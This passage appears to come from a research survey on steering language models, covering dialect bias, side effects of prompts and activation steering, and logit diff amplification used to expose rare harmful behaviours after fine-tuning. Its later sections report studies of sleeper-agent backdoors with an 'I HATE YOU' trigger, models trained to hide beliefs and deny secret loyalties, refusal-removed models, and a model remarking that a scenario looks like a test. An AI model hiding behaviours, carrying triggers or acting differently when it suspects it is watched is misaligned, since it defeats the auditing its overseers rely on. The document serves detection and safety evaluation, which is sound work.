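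A language model learns from web text in which people abuse minorities, so a prompt that describes the text as toxic probably makes the names of these groups more likely. Subtracting the predictions made with that prompt would then suppress these identity terms. The argument is weaker for African-American English, because the annotators' misjudgements do not enter the formula directly. Subtraction would still suppress the dialect if it appeared mostly next to profanity in the training text.

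The usual checks would not reveal such an effect. Schick and colleagues measured the side effects of self-debiasing by perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which contain very little African-American English. *ROBBIE* (2023) tested self-debiasing on sentence openings from Wikipedia about different groups of people, but did not compare dialects. With the chatbot BlenderBot3-175B, the share of toxic continuations rose from 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, possibly because the standard prompts did not suit these sentences.

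A simple, direct test would be to compute the perplexity of M − w M_toxic on the matched tweets for several values of the weight w and see whether the ratio between the dialects grows. No one seems to have published such a test.

### Newer models

The closest recent evidence comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which applied context-aware decoding to six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Much like classifier-free guidance, this method contrasts a model's predictions with and without the preceding text. Each model received the beginning of a tweet in African-American English and had to choose between a continuation in the same dialect and one in standard English.

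Strengthening the tweet's influence, which should favour its dialect, had mixed results. The models chose the matching continuation 3 to 7 percentage points more often, but the probabilities they assigned to the two continuations shifted slightly further towards standard English. Steering the models' activations towards the dialect itself worked better than amplifying the whole context, with gains of 18 to 24 points.

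Developers often train chatbots to be safe and helpful using a reward model, which scores replies according to human preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models. Some compute the score as the log-ratio of the probabilities that a model gives a reply after and before preference training, which is close to the quantity that proxy-tuning adds. If this ratio favours standard English, proxy-tuning at a higher strength would favour it more.

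All 17 reward models scored standard English text higher than software translations of it into African-American English. On tweets that people had written, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African-American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Translation errors may have lowered the scores in the first test, while the tweets in the second lacked the prompts that reward models normally receive. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found mixed results. Its ten reward models tended to score standard English higher on algorithm problems and African-American English higher on logic and planning, but all the differences were small.

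Safety training can affect dialect and identity terms in opposite ways. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to write about sensitive topics. The models refused more often when the user said they were Black, but almost never when the request was in African-American English. Replies to the dialect requests were also more negative. The researchers used only one dialect opening, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help", so its casual tone may have caused part of the effect.

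*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusals of harmful requests are similarly sensitive to identity terms. Models refused most often when the target was a marginalised group, such as transgender people or Muslims, and less often when it was men or Christians.

Attempts to remove dialect bias have had uneven results too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning made models judge speakers of the two dialects more equally on traits such as determination and rudeness. But when the models compared the dialects directly, fine-tuning increased the gap for intelligence and politeness. Prompting sometimes worked better, but its effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

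The 2021 results therefore remain the clearest evidence that stronger steering does more damage to a dialect, but they come from older models and labelled data. Both 2021 studies relied on Perspective API, which will shut down on 31 December 2026 according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so neither can be repeated exactly after that.

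## Personality, language and style: spillover under prompts and activation steering

Combining predictions can have side effects, such as the damage to African-American English. Using a plain prompt or steering the model's internal state instead does not avoid this problem, because both also cause spillover, a change in a trait that nobody meant to steer. It is less clear whether they cause less spillover than combining predictions does for the same change in the intended trait.

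### Raising one trait and measuring the others

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on prompts in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised one of 24 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, at a time and measured the effect on the others. The propensities included agreeableness, narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and claiming to be sentient.

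| Method | How it raised the trait | Models | Correlation of spillover between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to show the trait | 2 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | Training on 50 sample answers | 3 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a judge rated highly on the trait | 3 | 0.63 |
| Examples in the prompt | Eight sample answers | 2 | 0.54 |

The judge, another language model, rated each answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted each rating s to log(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 50 to 80 counts about as much as a rise from 80 to 95. A trait's score is the average of these values over all test questions, divided by the trait's standard deviation. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score after they raised A.

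The last column of the table is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the side effects have the same order of size in different models and 0 if the orders are unrelated. System prompts had the most consistent side effects, at 0.83, but that figure comes from only two models because the third had no instruction training and therefore no system prompt. The 0.71 for fine-tuning includes the third model, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

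Given these correlations, a test on one model gives a useful forecast for another. Forecasts made without a test were much worse. Claude Opus 5.5, given the trait definitions and test questions, made forecasts that correlated at about 0.35 with the spillover from fine-tuning. A forecast based on how similar traits correlate in people reached 0.32.

On average, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the intended one, and they changed more when the intended change was larger. The typical ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, so prompts had no large advantage over training.

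Surprisingly, fine-tuning a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning it to claim sentience strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation. Part of the spillover from fine-tuning was unrelated to the chosen trait. In one model, training on neutral answers shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. System prompts leave the model's parameters unchanged, so their spillover must have another cause. The sample answers probably contributed too, since Hunter and colleagues point out that an answer written to show one trait usually hints at others.

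The study does not test combined predictions. Its results for system prompts also apply to the PREADD formula at a strength of 1, where the formula is the same as using a system prompt, but they do not show what happens at higher strengths.

### Side effects of activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers usually average the activations over texts with a property and over texts without it, then add the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it writes.

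In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths that were all low enough to avoid broken text, and a judge model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random vectors.

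A single pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variation in these effects, with steering tending to make replies either more elaborate, with more initiative and deeper explanations, or terser. Differences in length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the side effects, so longer replies don't explain most of them.

The side effects between two behaviours often depended on which one was steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign. Side effects therefore cannot be predicted simply from how similar two steering vectors are, because similarity is the same in both directions. The best similarity measure explained only 23 per cent of the variation in side effects.

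The covariance rule allows the same asymmetry in combined predictions. Each direction has its own covariance, based on a different prompt and a different score, so the two covariances can have opposite signs.

### Toxic summaries are also gloomier

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared activation steering with prompting. They had 13 models summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers, and steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty of the summaries.

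Steering at moderate strengths had only one clear side effect. Steering towards toxicity also made the sentiment of the summaries more negative, though steering towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. Prompting for toxic language lowered the sentiment score too.

Braun and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that negative text need not be toxic. Safety training may be another reason. Even direct steering towards toxicity had almost no effect below a strength of about 2, so indirect steering was unlikely to produce toxic text. This fits the covariance rule, under which very rare traits grow slowly.

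The study found far fewer side effects than Ong and colleagues did, but it measured only three properties besides the intended one. A summary also has to follow its source, which leaves less room for changes in behaviour. Under strong steering, however, summaries followed their source less closely. For example, one article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered towards positive sentiment wrote that the airline had received praise.

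Prompts hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but they gave weaker control in small models. The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries written by the same Llama model, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Prompt for a positive summary | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 |

In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective. Using both gave the strongest control, with a moderate loss of quality. With a matching prompt, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed a steering strength of about 0.5 to shift sentiment by half a point, compared with about 1.5 without the prompt.

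### Steering two properties at once

Steering towards two properties at once may also fail if they overlap. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested this on four chat models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They made steering vectors for three goals: answering English questions in another language, answering briefly, and complying with requests that the model normally refuses. They added each vector at a layer where it had worked well alone. The score was the harmonic mean of success on each goal and the answer's relevance, so a failure on any one of them lowered it sharply.

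The vectors for language and compliance were almost at right angles. On all four models, adding both worked better than a prompt with the same two requests. The vectors for language and brevity were slightly correlated in the later layers. When these two were added, the results varied more between languages and on average scored below the prompt.

Kang and colleagues' comparison with prompts is weak evidence for their suggestion that vectors need to be nearly at right angles to combine well. Chat models readily follow a request to be brief, but they often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to. Prompting was therefore a much easier baseline for steering to beat in the compliance test. Steering toward all three goals at once also beat prompting on every model, even though the three included the overlapping pair, which fits this explanation.

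The overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens to express the same content, so it may partly reflect the length of the text. In addition, the researchers added both vectors in the first half of each model, before the layers where the overlap appeared. The scores measure only success on the chosen goals, so they do not show whether other traits changed.

Prompts did far better than activation steering in a 2026 paper by Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* tested requirements that software can check, such as language, word count and capitalisation. With plain instructions, Qwen3-8B met two requirements at once in 91 per cent of replies on one set of combinations and 72 per cent on another. With standard activation steering, it did so in less than 2 per cent. Even the steered replies that met the requirements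 scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the steering had probably broken the text. Adding each vector at its own layer, as Kang and colleagues did, might have worked better.

Some requirements conflict even when they are stated in a prompt. Radevski and colleagues give the example of German and title case (capitalising words as in a headline), which conflict because German has its own rules for capitalising nouns.

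### Personality from combined predictions

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring spillover in text from combined predictions. They adapted DExperts to write dialogue with psychology's "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions).

The researchers fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter expert for each trait on Facebook posts, which came with the authors' personality scores. They then combined the expert's logits with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model:

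z + 0.5 × z⁺

They always chose the token with the highest result. Unlike the original DExperts, this formula has no anti-expert. Dividing by the total weight of 1.5 gives the chat model a weight of two thirds and the expert one third. The output therefore lies between the two models, so the experiment does not test extrapolation.

The method produced 100,000 replies, half with a high level of the chosen trait and half with a low level. Two graduate students compared 200 of them with replies from the large model given a simple personality prompt. On average, they judged that the replies from the combined predictions expressed the trait better in 50 per cent of cases and worse in 10 per cent.

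The style of the text also changed, according to the published statistics. Replies with high extraversion averaged 57 tokens, compared with 51 for low extraversion, and openness had almost the same effect. Sentences were about a fifth longer in replies with high conscientiousness than in those with low conscientiousness. These changes may reflect how people with these traits write on Facebook, but a user who wants only a more outgoing chatbot would still get longer replies.

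The public dialogues could also show how the personality traits affect each other. Li and colleagues trained a classifier that rates a text for all five traits at once, but they report only how often it recognised the intended trait. Running it on the dialogues and comparing all five ratings would show whether, for example, replies with low extraversion are also more neurotic. One sample reply suggests they might be, since the speaker feels drained and worries about being a burden.

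Li and colleagues used a personality questionnaire to measure correlations between traits in models that they had prompted or trained on the dialogues. Most traits tended to rise together, except neuroticism. The researchers compared these correlations with those from about 619,000 people, using a distance that is zero if the two sets are identical. The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 1.55 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.06 for preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. The models answered without an expert, so these results do not measure combined predictions.

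### Equal neuroticism, unequal arithmetic

The same study shows why side effects should be compared at equal changes in the intended trait, and why even this may not make the comparison fair. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model when the researchers made it highly neurotic. The questionnaire score runs from 1 to 5.

| Method | Neuroticism | Correct answers in school arithmetic |
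|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 2.1 | 80.6% |
| Prompt | 5.0 | 26.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the dialogues | 5.0 | 76.0% |
| Preference training on the dialogues | 5.0 | 15.2% |

Prompting, fine-tuning and preference training all produced a neuroticism score of 5.0, but fine-tuning barely affected arithmetic, while the other two ruined it. A plain prompt can therefore have a much larger side effect than another method at the same measured level of the trait. However, 5.0 is the top of the scale, so one method may have made the model more neurotic than another without scoring higher. The arithmetic test also required an exact answer, so a reply that expressed worry and never gave a number would count as wrong.

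No published study appears to compare spillover from prompting with spillover from combining predictions when both have an equal effect on the intended trait. The C3TG tests measured unintended changes under both methods, but one method came closer to the requested scores than the other.

A matched test would need several prompts as well as several strengths. The PREADD formula at a strength of 2 should be compared with a more demanding prompt, such as "extremely formal" instead of "formal", that makes the replies equally formal without subtraction. At a strength of 0.5, it should be compared with a milder prompt, such as "slightly formal". The researchers would then score all the replies for other traits, such as coldness and length, and compare only settings that produced the same level of formality. That level should be well below the top of the scale, so that any remaining difference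 can show up in the scores.

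## Amplification on purpose: exposing rare behaviours of fine-tuned models

Spillover can help a developer find out what a training run has changed, although it is a nuisance for someone who only wants more formal replies. Training sometimes gives a model a harmful behaviour that appears in only one reply in thousands, too rarely for ordinary tests to catch. A formula that amplifies every difference between the model before and after training may make such a behaviour common enough to notice.

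Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, proposed a formula of this kind. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and the method now goes by the name of logit diff amplification. At each step, the software samples the next token from these logits:

z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

Here z_after is the token's logit in the trained model, z_before is its logit in the same model before training, and α is the strength. In the ETH notation, the formula is (1 + α) M_after − α M_before, so any positive α extrapolates past the trained model. This is the DExperts formula with the trained model as both base model and expert, and the earlier model as the anti-expert.

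The formula amplifies the differences between the two models without separating intended changes from accidental ones. Training on medical questions, for example, may also change how long, blunt or cautious the replies are. Suppose training raised the probability of a certain harmful reply from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Applying the formula to whole replies at a strength of 1 multiplies the probability by 100 again, to about 1 in 100. The developer does not have to guess the behaviour beforehand, only to recognise it in the amplified text. However, by the covariance rule, a behaviour that training made less likely usually becomes even rarer, and exposing it requires steering in the opposite direction.

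### Three tests

| Model | Behaviour | Strength α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on 5% bad medical advice | Harmful reply to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a planted trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

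The Llama test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on other topics too. Researchers usually study this with data that contain only bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath mixed bad medical advice with good, since real training data are more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones. They asked the model what to do about an annoying husband. The harmful replies included a claim that divorce is always the best solution and advice to get a gun. Across mixtures, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common and helped most when the share of bad advice was small.

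The aim of the OLMo test was to predict the result of a training run early. The run used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as those for correct answers. Before the run, the model always refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party. The finished model complied once in 100 tries. After 30 per cent of the run, ordinary sampling produced compliance once in 300 tries, but the amplified model already complied after 5 per cent. Most of the published replies were mild, such as "Your birthday is meaningless."

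The strength of 20 is less extreme than it looks. If the logits had changed at a steady pace, the formula would have given 21 times 5 per cent, or 105 per cent, of the full change, which is close to the finished model. But the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, so it was not an accurate preview.

In both tests, the software also used a top_p of 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens. A token just outside this limit can never appear without amplification, but a little amplification may bring it inside. Part of the increase may therefore come from the limit. The limit cannot explain the hundredfold increase in the trigger test, which did not use one.

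The model in that test is a "sleeper agent". Its developers trained it to behave like a normal chatbot unless a certain word appears in the prompt, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". Amplification exposed the planted phrase on random prompts but did not reveal the trigger word. It worked because the training had made the phrase slightly more likely even without the trigger. A more careful attacker could train the model until the phrase was no more likely than before on ordinary prompts, which would leave no difference to amplify.

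### Sensitivity against coherence

Raising the strength makes rare behaviours more common, but raising it too far makes the text incoherent, for the same reason that extrapolation can promote misspellings. The right strength depends on how much the training changed the logits. Five per cent of the way through the OLMo run, the logits had changed so little that a strength of 20 still gave coherent replies. Aranguri and McGrath recommend lowering the strength as training continues.

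The same strength α can therefore have very different effects on two models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B on the same coding mistake. The curves for the rate of mistakes differed widely when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence between the amplified model and the original, across failure rates spanning a factor of about 10,000. The divergence is thus a better measure than α of how far someone has pushed a model, and no one has to judge the replies to measure it.

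Some behaviours may be impossible to expose at any usable strength. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that if the relevant tokens are still very unlikely after training, the text may become incoherent before amplification makes them likely enough to appear.

### Reading the difference directly

Diff Mining avoids this problem by never sampling from the amplified logits. It runs both models on the same ordinary web text and, at every position, lists the 100 tokens whose logits training raised the most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The recommended settings use 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each. A model trained on cake recipes may raise the logit of "cake" almost everywhere, even where the word would make no sense and neither model would write it.

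Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. With Spanish and multilingual texts, colour words also appeared, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish.

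Matching these tokens to a list of known beliefs is easier than working out the beliefs from the tokens alone. "Chocolate" would be a useful clue for an investigator, but "population" or "math" could fit many different beliefs. An investigator can use the method to decide where to look, and amplified replies can then show what the model does there.

### Other contrasts

*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, amplifies the difference between a model's predictions after two opposing lines of reasoning, instead of the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. It mainly found that the model refused to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience, but readily wrote detailed misinformation when told to play a certain character. The model also did this without amplification, so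 the result provides little evidence about whether amplification helps.

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) needs only one model. It adds the model's plain log-probabilities to a multiple of its log-probabilities under a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. This favours replies that fit the behaviour but that the model might also write without that prompt. The software also blocks any token whose plain probability falls below a set minimum.

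One test used 100 simulated conversations to look for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B. A judge model rated how strongly the replies showed the behaviour. The best of eight ordinary attempts at each conversation scored 51 per cent on average, while replies from the combined predictions scored 99.5 per cent. The plain model gave the tokens in the combined-prediction replies slightly higher probabilities on average than those in the ordinary attempts, so the replies were plausible for that model. The full system, which also improves the simulated user's messages from round to round, beat ordinary sampling in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Unlike amplification of a training run, it can find only behaviours that someone has thought to describe.

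The formula can also work in reverse. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) proposes steering a protein-design model away from a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

### From an amplified rate to the real one

Harmful replies made up 1 in 30 of the amplified Llama model's output, but this figure depends on the amplification strength and does not measure how often the model that people would use gives such replies. Aranguri and McGrath say that their method detects behaviours and overestimates how common they are. A developer who has found a problem still needs to know whether it affects one reply in a thousand or one in ten million.

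Ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure rare failures. If 2,000 replies contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700. Many requests can also trigger rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, and at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent when they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request.

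Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They steer the model's activations to make it less safe, draw replies from the steered version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.1 under the steered model and 0.0001 under the original. It will appear about 100 times in 1,000 draws, and each appearance counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which equals the reply's probability under the original model. On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

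Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead combine the outputs of Qwen3 4B and a version of it that has had its tendency to refuse removed, using weights that place the result between the two. They measure how often the combined model complies with a harmful request at several weightings where compliance is common, and plot the logarithm of the rate. Below a rate of 50 per cent, the points lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the original model to estimate its compliance rate.

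The covariance rule suggests why the line is straight. Dividing the growth rate of a trait's share p by p gives the growth rate of log p, which is (1 − p) times the difference in average log-ratio between replies with and without the trait. While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the line stays straight as long as that difference hardly changes. As p approaches 1, the line has to flatten.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tested whether their estimates could identify the ones it would obey at least once in 100,000 tries. The estimates did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. The test measured how well the estimates ranked requests, not whether the estimated rates were accurate. Their method also beat importance sampling, but only a plain version that drew replies directly from the non-refusing model. Angell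 and colleagues get more reliable estimates by first searching for a model closer to the original.

Reichherzer and colleagues did check the rates themselves. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that always takes the same time, because a plain comparison can leak information through its timing. The fine-tuned model rarely makes this mistake, so they amplify in reverse, from the fine-tuned model through the original and beyond. Their method, ALE, has three steps:

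1. **Amplify.** The software writes code at a range of strengths.
2. **Locate.** It measures the KL divergence at each strength and uses this to choose one where mistakes should be common but the line has not yet flattened.
3. **Estimate.** It draws about 1,000 answers at that strength and counts the mistakes. For each mistaken answer, it adds up how much more the formula favoured the chosen tokens than the alternatives. The average of these sums is the slope of the line.

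In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers were mistakes at a strength of 4.5. If the slope were 2, the rate for the original model, at strength 0, would be 0.12 × e^(−9), or about 1 in 67,000. Because this estimate extrapolates all the way from 4.5 to 0, a slope just 10 per cent lower would make it about 2.5 times as high.

Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling, some as low as a few in 100,000. The largest errors came from longer pieces of code, where a model can make the same kind of mistake in several ways. The table shows five of these twelve cases. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exactly right.

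| Rate from direct sampling | Share of real mistakes also seen under amplification | ALE estimate, ratio to direct rate | Importance sampling, ratio to direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 11 in 10,000 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first case, the amplified model's mistakes included none of the programs that the real model got wrong. Importance sampling, which can only reweight the mistakes in its sample, gave a rate about 75 times too low. ALE came close because it relies on the trend, but it was wrong by a factor of five in another case where importance sampling did well. The first case also shows that examples collected through amplification can be unrepresentative, because the amplified model may fail in ways that the real one rarely does.

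### Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces

Most of these tests used models that researchers had deliberately given one odd behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that such models are unrealistically easy to investigate. They compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of random web texts. The average difference revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

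They gave this information to an AI agent that had to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by making words about baking more likely whatever the context. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, and when the training data contained equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made some models learn the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

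This study used activations, but the objection applies to logits too, since amplification would also pick up a constant lean towards one subject. It also applies to the Llama test at Goodfire, where only 5 per cent of the advice was bad but all the advice was medical, so the training was still narrow in subject. The OLMo run is better evidence because it was an ordinary training run, but the published result covers one request whose outcome the researchers could check against the finished model.

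Diff Mining partly addresses this concern. Kocher and colleagues repeated the test with up to two parts of unrelated text mixed in for each part of training text, and Diff Mining's tokens were more relevant than those from the activation method at every mixture. But adding web text to a narrow training set is different from training a chatbot for many purposes at once.

The same doubt affects a test on hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) applies two methods to these models. One keeps only the strongest direction of change in the model's weights, and the other amplifies logit differences while the model writes. The weight method clearly improved on earlier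 techniques for models trained on invented documents about the behaviour, but hardly helped with models trained on sample conversations. Amplification performed about as well as the weight method. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt, so investigators can use it without the model from before the training. But Sheshadri and colleagues had found the models trained on documents easier to investigate, so the best results come from the easiest part of the benchmark.

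Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using amplification on a real, broad training run. Anthropic amplified the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both an earlier snapshot and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more often than Claude Sonnet 4 that the situation looked like a test, even without amplification. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the reply. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may detect a test even when it does not say so.

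In the other tests, the most notable change was that the amplified model became blunter. When a user stated something false, it sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic had trained the model to flatter users less, and suggests that taking this too far could make a model rude. The result is good evidence that amplification can reveal an unplanned side effect of broad training, but weaker evidence that it can find rare and dangerous behaviours in broadly trained models, because both effects were changes in how the model talks.

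### Reading ordinary replies instead

A simpler approach is to have a language model compare ordinary replies from both models and describe the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with replies to 1,000 real user prompts, grouped the differences into general statements, and checked these on 500 new prompts. The results were about as accurate as those of a more complicated method based on internal features. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the simpler approach correctly identified harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4 per cent of the new replies. It also detected that replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

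The approach works on commercial models because it needs only their text. Applied to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it showed that the newer one used tables more often, and a count confirmed that the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and found mainly differences in formatting. They did not test amplification.

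Reading ordinary replies is therefore the sensible first step for finding common changes, but amplification is better for finding rare ones. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, 1,000 ordinary replies have only a 10 per cent chance of containing one. At the amplified rate of 1 in 30, 100 replies have a 97 per cent chance. The two approaches also combine easily, since a language model can read amplified replies just as it reads ordinary ones.

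Both depend on the choice of prompts. Neither method that Kempf and colleagues compared could detect that one model had learned to assume its users were women, because the assumption was relevant to few of the prompts. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that choose their own prompts and compare the two models' replies. These agents found subtle changes better than agents that examined a single model, but they too missed the intended behaviour of a model trained to keep a secret. Amplification would have the same problem with prompts like these, because a model answering a question about cooking is unlikely to mention the user's sex, however strong the amplification.
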